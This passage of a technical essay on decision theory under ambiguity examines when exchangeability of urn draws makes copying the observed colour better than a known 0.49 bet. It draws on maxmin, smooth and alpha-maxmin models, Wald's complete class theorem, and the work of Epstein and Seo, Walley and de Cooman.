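- The alpha-maxmin criterion gives weight α to the lowest value and 1 − α to the highest. Both are at least 0.50 for copying, so every α between 0 and 1 gives the same ranking.
- The smooth model applies an increasing function φ to each value before averaging. Every term in the average is larger for copying, so the average is larger too, however strongly φ curves.

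The bettor who is sure that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7 valued a plain bet on green at 0.3 under maxmin, so she took the known bet. She values the copying rule at 0.5, so she prefers it to the known bet if she can choose a rule in advance. With α = 0.7, copying is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.524. The smooth bettor with a square-root φ, who thought p equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, also preferred the known bet to a plain bet on green, by 0.7 to 0.692. For her, copying scores √0.58, about 0.762, because its chance of winning is 0.58 at both compositions and so is not ambiguous.

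Kuzmics and colleagues call a model monotone if it permits only undominated rules. Their examples include maxmin expected utility, the smooth model, the variational and multiplier preferences common in macroeconomics, and Truman Bewley's model of incomplete preferences. A few models are deliberately non-monotone, and these can allow a dominated choice.

Copying the observed colour dominates the known bet across urn compositions, but not across sequences of draws. Copying pays 1 on gg and yy and 0 on gy and yg, while the known bet is worth 0.49 on each, so neither is better on every sequence. Someone who thinks only about sequences, and has no view on how the draws are related, therefore sees no dominance.

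### Where exchangeability does its work

An expected utility maximizer rejects the known bet even if she doesn't consider the draws exchangeable. Her probabilities for the two colours add up to 1 both before the first draw and after any sample, so at least one of the two bets has a better chance of winning than 0.49. For example, if she thinks the person drawing alternates colours, she will bet on yellow after green rather than take the known bet.

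Exchangeability affects which colour she backs. Without it, each of the 16 rules that never use the known bet in the two-draw problem is optimal under some probability measure. If her beliefs are a mixture of i.i.d. draws, seeing more yellows can't make her more confident of green. Setting aside bettors who are certain that the urn has only one colour, Kuzmics and colleagues show that only six rules can then be optimal: GGGG, GGGY, GGYY, GYGY, GYYY and YYYY. GGYY and GYGY are optimal only if she is exactly indifferent after a mixed sample, because gy and yg lead to the same beliefs about the next draw. A prior that treats the two colours symmetrically produces that indifference.

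For an ambiguity-averse bettor, exchangeability can decide whether she uses the known bet at all. Suppose a maxmin bettor's set of priors contains every probability measure over sequences, including one under which the second ball is certain to differ from the first. The copying rule and every other rule that ever backs a colour are then worth 0 to her, so she takes the known bet after either draw. If the set is instead restricted to mixtures of i.i.d. draws, every remaining measure gives a match a chance of at least one half, and copying becomes her best rule.

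In an appendix, Kuzmics and colleagues try to derive the same result for mixed samples in the two-draw problem from axioms about preferences, without assuming that the bettor thinks about compositions. They assume transitivity, and Symmetry for the draws from the unknown urn. They also assume that, for any given three draws from the unknown urn, the bettor would rather win when the ball from the known urn is red than when it is white, since the known urn has 51 red balls and 49 white.

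Their argument begins with a rule that takes the known bet after gy and yg, and so wins there if the known ball is white. On gyy and ygg, they move the prize from white to red, which is a strict improvement. The new act wins on gyg and ygy if the known ball is white, and on gyy and ygg if it is red. They then swap the first two draws when the known ball is red, so that gyy becomes ygy and ygg becomes gyg. The act now wins on gyg and ygy whatever the known ball is, so it bets on green after gy and yellow after yg. If the bettor is indifferent to the swap, she strictly prefers this rule to the original one.

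But Symmetry, as the paper defines it, doesn't justify that swap. It reorders the draws for both colours of the known ball at once, while the argument reorders them only for red. So a bettor can satisfy both assumptions and still choose the known bet. Suppose she treats all eight sequences of three draws as equally likely, takes the square root of her chance of winning given each sequence, and averages the results. Reordering the draws never changes her score, and moving a prize from white to red raises it. On each of the four sequences that begin with a mixed sample, the known bet scores √0.49 = 0.7. Backing green after gy and yellow after yg scores 1 on two of them and 0 on the other two, an average of 0.5.

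One can repair the argument by also requiring that order stay irrelevant when the draws are reordered only if the known ball has a particular colour. This is reasonable if the two urns are unrelated. Any bettor who ranks acts by their chances of winning at each composition meets the requirement, because reordering independent draws doesn't change those chances. The bettor in the counterexample fails it because she is averse to uncertainty about the sequence itself, including the part that would be ordinary risk if she knew the composition.

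### Raiffa's coin and the observed draw

Raiffa's 1961 reply to Ellsberg used the same kind of hedge. A fair coin that chooses between green and yellow has m = ½ in the formula above, so it wins with chance one half at every composition. Copying the draw wins with chance ½ + 2(p − ½)², where the extra term is the value of the information in the draw. Copying protects the bettor from her ignorance of the urn, as the coin does, but the draw also reduces that ignorance, so she doesn't need a coin once she has a draw to copy.

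Choosing a colour by coin flip gives a one-half chance of winning even if the urn changes between draws or the person drawing cheats, provided that nobody knows how the coin will land. Copying the observed colour is less robust because it relies on the two draws having something in common.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three problems with Raiffa's argument. First, it assumes that the bettor evaluates the coin separately for each colour of ball. She could equally well evaluate it separately for heads and for tails, and would then face an unknown chance either way. Second, it assumes that she may choose the colour, but Ellsberg had pointed out that he never invited anyone to choose both a colour and an urn freely. Third, it assumes that she will abide by the result of the toss.

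Saito represents the disagreement about the coin by a number δ between 0 and 1, the degree to which a person believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. For a maxmin bettor with the interval [0.3, 0.7], the coin is worth 0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ). Because the known chance is so close to one half, she prefers the coin to the known bet only if δ is above 0.95, so even a slight doubt about the hedge makes her choose the known bet.

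The problem about the choice of colour does not carry over to the copying rule, because the bettor picks from a list of rules that includes copying. Commitment is a problem only if she can change her bet after the first draw. The problem about the order of evaluation does carry over, because if she considers a green draw and a yellow draw separately, she faces a bet of unknown chance in each case. But the case for evaluating the rule separately for each possible composition of the urn is fairly strong here. Although the ball that settles the bet is drawn after the ball she copies, her uncertainty is about the urn's contents, which were fixed before either draw.

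### Wald's complete class theorem

A hedge against the known bet exists for reasons that are not specific to this problem. Abraham Wald studied rules that turn data into decisions and judged each rule by how well it performs under every possible state of the world. In 1947 he proved his complete class theorem, which states, roughly, that one loses nothing by considering only rules that are optimal for some prior, or limits of such rules. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) covers the case of finitely many distributions and decisions, which includes the urn. *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory* (Furtado, 2022) gives axioms for preferences over rules of this kind.

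The core of the theorem has a short proof for the urn. There are 101 compositions, so each betting rule gives a list of 101 winning chances, one per composition. Randomizing between rules averages their lists, so the lists available to someone with a coin or a die form a convex set. Suppose no available list beats rule r's list at every composition.

1. The lists that beat r at every composition also form a convex set, and by assumption it does not overlap with the available one.
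2. A hyperplane therefore separates the two sets. In other words, there are 101 weights, not all zero, such that every list that beats r has a weighted sum at least as high as that of any available list.
3. None of the weights can be negative. Otherwise one could raise the corresponding entry of a list that beats r, without limit, and push its weighted sum below that of r.
4. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior over compositions, and r has the highest expected chance of winning under that prior.

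If a rule is optimal for no prior, some randomized rule beats it at every composition. Taking the known bet after every sample is optimal for no prior, so some randomized rule must beat it at every composition. Raiffa's coin is one such rule. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) point out that a 1984 lemma by the game theorist David Pearce contains the same result, and that related results go back to Wald.

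Kuzmics (2017) concludes in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that a person who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that expected utility cannot represent, but she always chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. This applies even to Wald's own minmax rule, which guards against the worst case. In the urn example, the maxmin bettor with the interval [0.3, 0.7] and an expected utility maximizer with a uniform prior both choose the copying rule, so an observer could not tell them apart from that choice.

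Kuzmics's conclusion depends on the bettor being able to randomize and to abide by the outcome. The theorem promises only that a randomized rule does better, and observed draws do not always provide a substitute. Consider a maxmin bettor with just two priors. Under one of them p is certainly 0.6, and under the other it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. With one observed draw, her three best rules have these chances of winning:

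| Rule | p certainly 0.6 | p equally likely 0.3 or 0.7 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| GY (copying) | 0.520 | 0.580 | 0.520 |
| GK | 0.556 | 0.535 | 0.535 |

The bettor follows the rule GK, backing green after a green draw and taking the known bet after a yellow one. No unrandomized rule dominates GK. Tossing a coin to choose a colour after yellow would raise her chance of winning by 0.01(1 − p), but without the coin her choice is consistent with maxmin and inconsistent with expected utility. Comparison with the copying rule therefore shows only that a bettor who respects dominance won't always take the known bet; she may still take it after one of the two colours.

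In some problems the data can always replace the coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics study investors who place limit orders, which state in advance how much to buy or sell at each price. In a simplified version of their example, an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and its price is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2, whatever the asset's value. A risk-neutral maxmin investor who thinks the chance of the high value could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75 won't trade at either price if she learns the price before deciding. But an order to buy one unit at −0.2 and sell one at 0.2 earns 0.2 on average whatever the asset turns out to be worth, so it dominates staying out. In their general model, where prices may be informative, they show that any order expected utility can't explain is dominated by a single limit order. Ambiguity aversion is therefore not needed to explain any undominated order, although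 economists had used it to explain why people stay out of the stock market.

### What the result assumes

The urn must get its ball back. If the person drawing keeps the first ball, an evenly split urn of N balls has N/2 − 1 balls of the observed colour among the remaining N − 1, and copying wins with chance

(N/2 − 1)/(N − 1).

This is 0.444 for N = 10 and 0.495 for N = 100. With 100 balls, copying still beats 0.49 whatever the composition, but by half the margin. With 50 balls or fewer, its chance of winning falls below 0.49 when the split is even or nearly even. With ten balls, copying is worse than the known bet if the urn holds five of each colour or four of one and six of the other. A maxmin bettor who thinks all eleven compositions of that urn are possible would always take the known bet, since every other unrandomized rule has a lower worst case.

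Yet all her priors are exchangeable. Because the sequence can't go on forever, the draws are not a mixture of i.i.d. draws and may be negatively correlated. Exchangeability of two draws is therefore not enough to justify the copying rule.

The advantage of GGYY over GKKY is more robust. Exchangeability of three draws makes gyg as likely as ygg, so the chance of winning on gyg or ygy equals the chance of ygg or ygy, which is the chance of the sample yg. This is exactly half the chance of a mixed sample, with or without replacement. So after a mixed sample, betting on the colour of the first draw beats the known bet even in the urn of ten balls, if the bettor judges by the chances at each composition.

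Green and yellow must also be the only colours. With three colours, the chance that copying the observed colour wins is the sum of the squares of the three colours' shares, which can be as low as 1/3. At that minimum, copying still beats a known chance of 0.33, but not one of 0.49.

The argument requires the urn's composition to be the same for both draws. If the observed ball comes from an urn that is 30 per cent green and the next from one that is 70 per cent green, betting on the observed colour wins with chance 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A bettor who can't rule this out has a reason to prefer the known bet, even if she doesn't know which draw comes from which urn.

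Finally, she has to judge the rule before she sees the draw, because the guarantee of one half averages over green and yellow samples. Once she has seen the ball, she holds a plain bet on one colour and may want to switch to the known bet, as she might after Raiffa's coin has landed.

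## Many priors over one shared composition

Symmetry makes a bettor indifferent between an act and its reordering, but under maxmin it doesn't require her to believe that all the draws come from the same urn. Suppose she knows that exactly one draw will come from an urn that is 30 per cent green and the rest from an urn that is 70 per cent green, but she has no idea which draw will be the odd one. Her set of priors then contains one prior for each draw that could be the odd one, along with all mixtures of these priors. Epstein and Seo make the same point with a sequence of coin tosses, exactly one of which is biased.

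If the first draw is the odd one, gy has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and yg has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so this prior is far from exchangeable. But swapping the first two draws gives the prior under which the second draw is the odd one, which is also in her set. Epstein and Seo prove that, for a maxmin bettor, Symmetry requires only that her set contain every reordering πP of each prior P in it.

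The proof uses the fact that πf has the same expected utility under P as f has under πP, so replacing f by πf has the same effect as reordering every prior in the set. If the set contains all the reorderings of its members, reordering leaves it unchanged, and she is indifferent between f and πf. Conversely, if she is always indifferent, the set and its reordered version represent the same preferences. Only one set of priors represents a maxmin bettor's preferences, so the two sets must be the same.

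The bettor in the example values a bet on green at 0.3 on any draw, because that draw may be the odd one. The copying rule wins with probability 0.42 if either the observed draw or the next one is odd, so she values it at 0.42. Of the nine rules with one observed draw, taking the known bet whichever colour is observed has the best worst case, at 0.49. So a maxmin bettor can satisfy Symmetry, know a good deal about the urns, and still take the known bet every time.

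### Ruling out a hedge between draws

Although she values green on the first draw and green on the second at 0.3 each, she values the half-half mixture of the two bets at 0.5, because at most one of the two draws can be odd. The two bets are reorderings of each other, so her wish to mix them reveals a suspicion that the draws differ. Epstein and Seo's axiom of Strong Exchangeability rules this out. For every act f that depends on finitely many draws, every reordering π and every α between 0 and 1, it requires

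αf + (1 − α)πf ∼ f,

where ∼ means that she is indifferent. Setting α = 0 gives Symmetry. For an expected utility maximizer the axiom adds nothing to Symmetry, since an average of two equally good acts is exactly as good as either. For a maxmin bettor the mixture could be better, and the axiom forbids that.

The axiom still allows her to hedge against the urn's composition. Suppose all draws come from one urn whose proportion of green, p, is between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet on green on the first draw and a bet on yellow on the second are worth 0.3 each, and their half-half mixture has expected utility ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 at every composition. She strictly prefers the mixture, but this doesn't violate the axiom because no reordering of the draws turns a bet on green into a bet on yellow.

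For a maxmin bettor and an unlimited sequence of draws, Epstein and Seo prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- She satisfies Strong Exchangeability.
- Every prior in her set is exchangeable.
- Every prior in her set is a mixture of i.i.d. laws.

De Finetti's theorem connects the last two. Write F(p) for the expected utility of an act f when the composition is p. The bettor then values f at

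U(f) = min over μ in M of ∫ F(p) dμ(p),

where M is a set of probability distributions over compositions. The members of M may disagree about which compositions are likely, but under each of them a single composition governs every draw. The set of beta distributions in the imprecise beta model, a standard way to learn from a sample without a unique prior, is one example of such an M.

Bets on a single draw may reveal nothing about M. Suppose M contains every distribution whose average is one half. She then values bets on green and yellow at 0.5 each, as she would if she were sure that the urn was half green. With two draws, she values bets on gg and yy at 0.25 each, and she values a bet that the colours differ at 0 because the urn might hold only one colour. These three values add up to 0.5, although exactly one of the bets must win.

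### Why every prior must be exchangeable

If every prior is exchangeable, then f, πf and any mixture of them have the same expected utility under each prior, and therefore the same lowest expected utility across the priors. The proof of the converse uses minimising priors, which are the priors that give an act its lowest expected utility.

1. Take a prior that minimises the mixture of f and πf. Under this prior the mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of those of f and πf, and neither can fall below its own minimum. Strong Exchangeability makes the mixture worth no more than f or πf, so both must be at their minimum. The same prior therefore minimises f and πf.
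2. Now choose an act f that only one prior P minimises. By the first step, P also minimises πf.
3. The expected utility of πf under P is that of f under πP, so πP minimises f as well. Symmetry puts πP in the set. As P was the only minimising prior for f, πP and P are the same. This holds for every reordering, so P is exchangeable.
4. Priors of this kind are corners of the set. Every other member is a mixture of corners or a limit of such mixtures, and mixtures and limits of exchangeable measures are exchangeable.

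In the example with the odd draw, only the prior that makes the first draw odd minimises the bet on green on the first draw, and a different prior minimises the bet on green on the second. Mixing the two bets helps because no single prior minimises both.

The case for the copying rule assumed that the bettor evaluates each rule by its chances of winning at the various compositions. By the theorem, this follows from indifference between acts for a maxmin bettor, so we no longer need to assume it. Copying wins with chance at least one half under every prior in her set, so she rejects the rule of always taking the known bet.

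Strong Exchangeability also excludes the bettor who served as a counterexample to the axiomatic argument of Kuzmics and colleagues. She treats all sequences as equally likely and averages the square roots of her chances of winning. She values a bet on gy at 0.25 and a half-half mixture of that bet with a bet on yg at 0.354, so she prefers to hedge between two bets that differ only in the order of the draws.

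A bettor can satisfy the axiom and still take the known bet in some cases. For example, the maxmin bettor with two priors, one certain that p = 0.6 and the other giving equal probability to p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, satisfies the axiom and takes the known bet after a yellow draw.

### Prices and swaps

The statistician Peter Walley arrived at the same sets of priors by asking about prices. In Walley's theory a person need not have one fair price for an act. She has a highest price at which she will buy it, its lower prevision, and a lowest price at which she will sell it. In between she may be undecided. Her buying prices are coherent if they meet three conditions:

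- She will pay at least the lowest payoff of an act.
- Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number multiplies her price by the same number.
- She will pay at least as much for two acts together as for the two separately.

Prices meet these conditions exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability measures. Maxmin uses the same formula, but its bettor behaves differently. With p between 0.3 and 0.7, Walley's bettor buys the bet on green at prices below 0.3 and sells it at prices above 0.7. Given a choice between that bet and the known bet, she may have no preference, whereas the maxmin bettor takes the known bet.

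Walley's exchangeability condition requires the bettor to be willing to swap any act f for its reordering πf at no charge, which means that the lower prevision of πf − f is at least 0. Equal prices for f and πf do not guarantee this. The bettor who expects one odd draw will pay up to 0.3 for a bet on green on the first draw, and the same for the second. But she would want a payment of 0.4 to swap one bet for the other, because the bet she gives up might have a 0.7 chance of winning and the one she receives a 0.3 chance.

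De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2009) explain in *Exchangeable lower previsions* that the bettor accepts all such swaps exactly when every measure in her set is exchangeable. The one-line proof is that if neither πf − f nor f − πf has a negative expected value under any measure, then f and πf have the same expected value under all of them. Epstein and Seo remark that results in Walley's framework follow almost by definition, while their own theorem needs heavier mathematics.

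Strong Exchangeability refers only to choices between acts, while Walley's condition refers to trades that can lose utility. Halving such a trade and adding ½ turns it into an act, the half-half mixture of πf and the act that pays 1 − f. For the bet on green on the first draw, this mixture is half a bet on green on the second draw and half a bet on yellow on the first. A maxmin bettor with exchangeable priors values it at 0.5, the same as a bet on a fair coin. The bettor who expects one odd draw values it at 0.3, so an experimenter could tell the two bettors apart with a single choice.

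De Cooman and colleagues prove versions of de Finetti's theorem directly for buying prices. For N exchangeable draws, the bettor prices acts as if the balls were drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls and she had coherent prices for bets on its contents. For an unlimited sequence, every act on finitely many draws corresponds to a polynomial F(p). The polynomial for the copying rule is 1 − 2p + 2p². Her price for an act depends only on its polynomial, so one coherent set of prices for polynomials determines her prices for all these acts.

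Their proof relies on expressions known as Bernstein polynomials. In n draws the chance of exactly k greens is

n!/(k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Any polynomial of degree n or less is a weighted sum of these n + 1 expressions in exactly one way. The weights are the payoffs of an act that depends only on the number of greens, and her price for that act can serve as the price of the polynomial. Using more draws than necessary gives the same price, because adding a draw that never affects the payoff doesn't change her price for the act.

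Her prices for acts on finitely many draws also determine a price for every continuous function of p, because polynomials can approximate any such function as closely as one likes. They need not determine a price for a bet that p exceeds one half, because its payoff jumps at that point. De Cooman and colleagues also show that if h is continuous, her price for an act that pays h evaluated at the share of greens in n draws approaches her price for h(p) as n grows.

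### From one price to many

Exchangeability can constrain what a bettor should pay for one bet given her price for another. Suppose she will pay 0.4 for a bet on green on one draw and otherwise judges only that the draws are exchangeable. If there are just two draws, she need not pay anything for a bet that both are green, because the draws might always be one green and one yellow. If the sequence is unlimited, she should be willing to pay up to 0.16 for a bet that two draws are both green, since the average of p², where p is the long-run proportion of greens, is at least the square of the average of p. *Exchangeability and sets of desirable gambles* (De Cooman and Quaeghebeur, 2012) gives a general method for combining particular judgements with exchangeability.

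One framework describes a person by the gambles she would accept, where a gamble may lose as well as win. This gives more detail than prices do, because two people with the same prices can disagree about whether to accept a gamble whose price is exactly zero. A bettor judges the draws exchangeable if adding f − πf to any gamble she would accept never makes it unacceptable, where f is any gamble on the draws and πf is the same gamble with the draws reordered by any permutation π.

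De Cooman and Quaeghebeur consider a gamble that pays 1 if two draws match and −1 if they differ. Its expected payoff at composition p is (2p − 1)², which is zero for a half-green urn and positive for every other. They show that exchangeability doesn't oblige her to accept this gamble, even when the sequence is unlimited, but does oblige her to accept it with any sure payment added, however small. Exchanging the known bet for the copying rule is worth half this gamble plus a sure 0.01, so she must make that exchange.

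With a margin of 0.01, she doesn't need an unlimited sequence either. Judging N draws exchangeable is equivalent to treating them as draws without replacement from an urn of N balls, where copying's chance of winning can fall below 0.49 only if N is 50 or less. A bettor who judges 51 draws exchangeable is therefore committed to preferring the copying rule to the known bet.

Another example shows how a reasonable judgement about a short sequence can fail when the sequence is longer. Someone sees one black and one white marble go into a seemingly empty urn. Confident that two draws will differ in colour, she accepts a gamble that pays 1 if they do and loses 3 if they match. If there turns out to be a third marble and she still judges the draws exchangeable, the gamble has a negative expected payoff for every possible urn. With two marbles of one colour and one of the other, two draws differ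 with probability 2/3, so her expected loss is 1/3. With three of one colour, she always loses 3.

*Exchangeable choice functions* (Van Camp and de Cooman, 2017) extends the representation to people who pick a set of acceptable options from a menu and may be unable to compare some of them. If such a person judges the draws exchangeable, her choice from any menu of acts on finitely many draws depends only on the acts' polynomials. With two observed draws, the rule that copies the first draw and the rule that copies the second both have the polynomial 1 − 2p + 2p². She therefore accepts both or neither whenever both are on the menu.

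### Preferences that maxmin does not describe

The results so far assume a set of priors or something equivalent to it. *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability* (De Castro and Al-Najjar, 2009) assumes much less. It requires preferences to be transitive, continuous and monotone, where monotone means that an act is at least as good as another if it pays at least as much on every sequence. The preferences may be incomplete and need not involve probabilities. The paper's version of exchangeability requires the bettor to be indifferent between an act and the average of any finite number of its reorderings.

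For a bet on green on the first draw, one such average combines equal parts of the bets on green on each of the first n draws, so it pays the share of greens among those draws. She is indifferent between the original bet and this average for every n, so by continuity she is also indifferent between the bet and an act that pays the long-run share of greens. De Castro and Al-Najjar prove that she must disregard all sequences on which this share never converges. The same argument applies to any other act that depends on finitely many draws. The act's long-run average payoff is F(p), where p is now the long-run share of greens. Given a further technical condition, her ranking of acts therefore depends only on their F(p).

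It follows that if every expected utility maximizer with exchangeable beliefs considers f at least as good as g, then so does she. All of them consider copying at least as good as a sure payoff of 0.5. If she prefers a sure 0.5 to a sure 0.49, then by transitivity she strictly prefers copying to the known bet. This holds even for a bettor with incomplete preferences, who may well be unable to compare a plain bet on green with the known bet.

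Under such weak assumptions, neither this averaging condition nor Strong Exchangeability implies the other, but they are equivalent for a maxmin bettor. The averaging condition includes indifference between f and ½f + ½πf, and one such mixture is enough for the proof with minimising priors.

De Castro and Al-Najjar defend their condition by arguing that it is incoherent to view experiments as similar while being unsure that they are. This is convincing if "similar" means governed by the same law. But a person may treat draws alike only because she has no information that distinguishes them, and then she can coherently suspect that they differ. The condition is reasonable for an urn that someone shakes between draws, but much less so for a coin that different people toss.

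Al-Najjar and De Castro (2014) develop the approach further in *Parametric representation of preferences*, which also covers transformations other than reorderings, such as dropping the first draw. They separate the bettor's subjective uncertainty about the composition from the chances at a given composition, which can be regarded as objective because frequencies determine them.

In their 2013 work on ambiguity and robust statistics, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Montrucchio start instead from a given set of possible laws, perhaps from a statistical model, and require the bettor to respect any ranking on which all these laws agree. If the given laws are the i.i.d. ones, this condition has the same practical effect as the result of De Castro and Al-Najjar.

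### Separating the compositions from the attitude

Bets on a single draw can't distinguish a maxmin bettor with p between 0.3 and 0.7 from an alpha-maxmin bettor who considers every p possible and gives weight 0.7 to the worst case, but bets on repeated draws from the same urn can. The table shows what five acts are worth to these two bettors and to a third, who follows the smooth model with a square-root φ and a uniform prior over compositions. Each entry is the sure payoff the bettor considers as good as the act.

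| Act | Maxmin, p from 0.3 to 0.7 | Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.7, p from 0 to 1 | Smooth, belief even from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on green on one draw | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Copying rule | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Bet that the long-run share of green is above 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Bet that it is above 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Bet that it is at most 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The first two bettors agree about the bet on green but not about the copying rule, and their bets on the long-run share show why. The maxmin bettor is practically certain that the share is at most 0.8, so compositions above 0.8 do not affect her choices. The alpha-maxmin bettor assigns a value of 0.30 both to a bet that the share is at most 0.8 and to a bet that it is higher, so she must consider compositions on both sides of 0.8. That value equals her 1 − α, the weight she gives to the best case.

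Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo turned this kind of test into a definition of relevance. A composition is relevant to a bettor if, for every interval around it, however narrow, there are two acts whose expected utilities are equal at every composition outside the interval but between which she is not indifferent. For the maxmin bettor in the table, the relevant compositions run from 0.3 to 0.7, and for the other two they run from 0 to 1. In the smooth model, the relevant compositions are those for which μ gives positive weight to every interval around them. Under mild conditions, making a bettor more or less averse to ambiguity doesn't change which compositions are relevant to her, so it is reasonable to treat them as what she perceives.

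Their main axiom is stronger than Symmetry. It requires her to be indifferent to reordering a bet even when the bet is only part of a mixture and the rest keeps its original order. Kuzmics and colleagues needed exactly this condition in their axiomatic argument, where the ball from the known urn acts as the mixing device and they reorder the draws only if that ball is red.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002) proposed another way to isolate perceived ambiguity. They say a person unambiguously prefers f to g if she still prefers f after mixing both with any third act in any proportion. They represent this part of her preferences by a set of probability measures and argue that the set describes the ambiguity she perceives. Their approach doesn't require repeated draws, so it applies to many more problems.

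Its weakness is that the set can change with her attitude toward ambiguity. Suppose a smooth bettor thinks that p is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances. If φ is linear, she maximizes expected utility, mixing two bets with a third never changes which she prefers, and the set contains only the equal mixture of the two laws. If φ is the square root, the set contains every mixture of the two laws, from certainty that p is 0.3 to certainty that it is 0.7. Her belief about the urn is the same in both cases, and so are the relevant compositions, 0.3 and 0.7. For repeated draws from one urn, relevance therefore seems the better guide to what she thinks possible.

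Klibanoff, Mukerji, Seo and Stanca (2022) later gave axioms for both the alpha-maxmin and the smooth model under symmetry of this kind. The table shows how much the two models differ. An alpha-maxmin bettor puts the same value on every bet on the long-run share that might win and might lose, so she values a bet on a share above 0.5 no more than a bet on a share above 0.8. The smooth bettor values these bets very differently, since she considers the first more than twice as likely to win as the second. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* gives a foundation for the smooth model that does not refer to any agreed statistical notion of a true law. Its laws are those the bettor would adopt if she had some further piece of information, which may be purely subjective. For the urn, that information would be the composition.

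Nobody can settle a bet on the long-run share of greens, but a bet on their share in a thousand draws would serve nearly as well. Even a complete record of such bets wouldn't always show whether a bettor's choices reflect belief or caution. Suppose the maxmin bettor has two priors, one that puts all its weight on 0.6 and one that splits its weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The relevant compositions are then 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. We could infer these compositions and both priors from her choices, but not whether she finds both priors credible or keeps one only to be careful.

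## Draws that look alike but may differ

Strong Exchangeability is too restrictive for someone who bets on a coin that different people toss in turn. It would make her certain that every toss has the same chance of heads, although she knows almost nothing about the tossers' techniques. A suitable model has to satisfy Symmetry and also let her suspect that the tosses differ.

### Symmetry of evidence and evidence of symmetry

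In 1991 Peter Walley distinguished symmetry of evidence from evidence of symmetry. This bettor's evidence is symmetric because she knows the same things about every toss. Evidence of symmetry would be information that the tosses are alike, for example that one machine makes them all.

*Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (de Cooman and Miranda, 2008) shows that the distinction matters even for a single coin toss. Suppose one gamble wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and another does the reverse. If the bettor knows that the coin and the tossing are perfectly symmetrical, she is indifferent between the gambles and would swap one for the other if paid a cent. If she knows nothing about the coin, which might even have two heads, she is undecided. She has no reason to prefer either gamble, but she might not swap for a cent. A single probability that treats heads and tails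 alike must be one half for both coins, so it cannot express this difference.

A set of priors can be symmetric even if some of the priors in it are not. De Cooman and Miranda call a set weakly invariant if swapping heads and tails turns each prior into one that is also in the set, and strongly invariant if the swap leaves each prior unchanged. The set of all chances of heads from 0 to 1 is weakly invariant, since the swap turns a chance of 0.2 into 0.8, for example. It is not strongly invariant, because the swap changes every chance except one half. The two conditions are the same when the set contains a single prior.

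For a sequence of draws, reorderings replace the swap. Symmetry then requires a maxmin bettor's set to be weakly invariant, and Strong Exchangeability requires it to be strongly invariant. Someone who knows nothing about the draws might keep every probability measure in her set. That set is weakly invariant, but most of its members are not exchangeable. De Cooman and Miranda therefore deny that ignorance alone can justify Laplace's rule of succession, which needs an exchangeable prior.

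Their distinction depends on how one interprets the set of priors. Suppose the bettor has one true prior and the set lists the candidates for it, perhaps because nobody has questioned her closely enough to identify it. Since her evidence is symmetric, her true prior must be exchangeable, and so must every candidate. This interpretation rules out a suspicion that the draws differ. To allow that suspicion, one has to accept that a reasonable person may have no single prior, not even one she has yet to discover.

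### What mixing two orders reveals

Symmetry makes the bettor indifferent between a bet on heads then tails and a bet on tails then heads. Under expected utility, a half-half mixture of the two bets is then as good as either. Strictly preferring the mixture therefore violates expected utility's Independence axiom, which requires her preference or indifference between two acts to stay the same when she mixes both with the same third act.

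Suppose that the tosses are independent and that each has its own chance of heads, anywhere in [0.3, 0.7]. The chances of heads on the first and second toss are a and b.

- Heads then tails has chance a(1 − b). The worst case is a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, so a maxmin bettor values the bet at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. She values tails then heads at 0.09 too, but its worst case is a = 0.7 and b = 0.3.
- The mixture pays one half whenever the tosses differ, so it is worth ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]. This is lowest when both chances are 0.3 or both are 0.7, and its value there is ½ × 0.42 = 0.21.

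If she were sure that the tosses shared one chance p in [0.3, 0.7], all three acts would be worth 0.21, the lowest value of p(1 − p). The possibility that the tosses differ lowers the value of each separate bet to 0.09 but leaves the mixture at 0.21. Epstein and Seo use the preference for the mixture as their behavioural test for a concern that the tosses may not be identical. This concern is a different motive for mixing from the wish to hedge against the coin's unknown bias, which would lead her to mix a bet on heads with a bet on tails.

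### Two axioms for unrelated differences

Epstein and Seo next look for axioms that allow this preference but treat the differences between tosses as unrelated. They say that two acts f and g do not hedge one another if mixing them brings no gain, which for a maxmin bettor with utility U means that

U(αf + (1 − α)g) = αU(f) + (1 − α)U(g) for every α between 0 and 1.

They also use products of acts, where f\*·f pays, on each sequence, the payoff of f\* times the payoff of f. If both acts are bets, the product is a bet that both win. For other acts, one can read each payoff as a lottery's chance of winning the prize, and the product as the chance that two independent lotteries both win.

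The Orthogonal Independence axiom applies to bets f and g that depend only on draws in a finite set I, and a bet f\* that depends only on finitely many draws outside I. If f and g do not hedge one another, then neither do f\*·f and f\*·g. Suppose that mixing a bet on heads on the first toss with a bet on heads on the second brings no gain. Mixing them should still bring no gain if both bets also require heads on the third toss, provided that the third person's technique is unrelated to the other two's.

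A stronger conclusion follows from the axiom. Acts that depend on different draws never hedge one another.

1. A constant act never hedges anything under maxmin, so f and 1 do not hedge one another. By the axiom, neither do f\*·f and f\*.
2. Multiply ½f\* + ½ by ½f + ½. The product is an equal mixture of f\*·f, f\*, f and 1. Using the axiom twice, one finds that its utility is the average of the four separate utilities.
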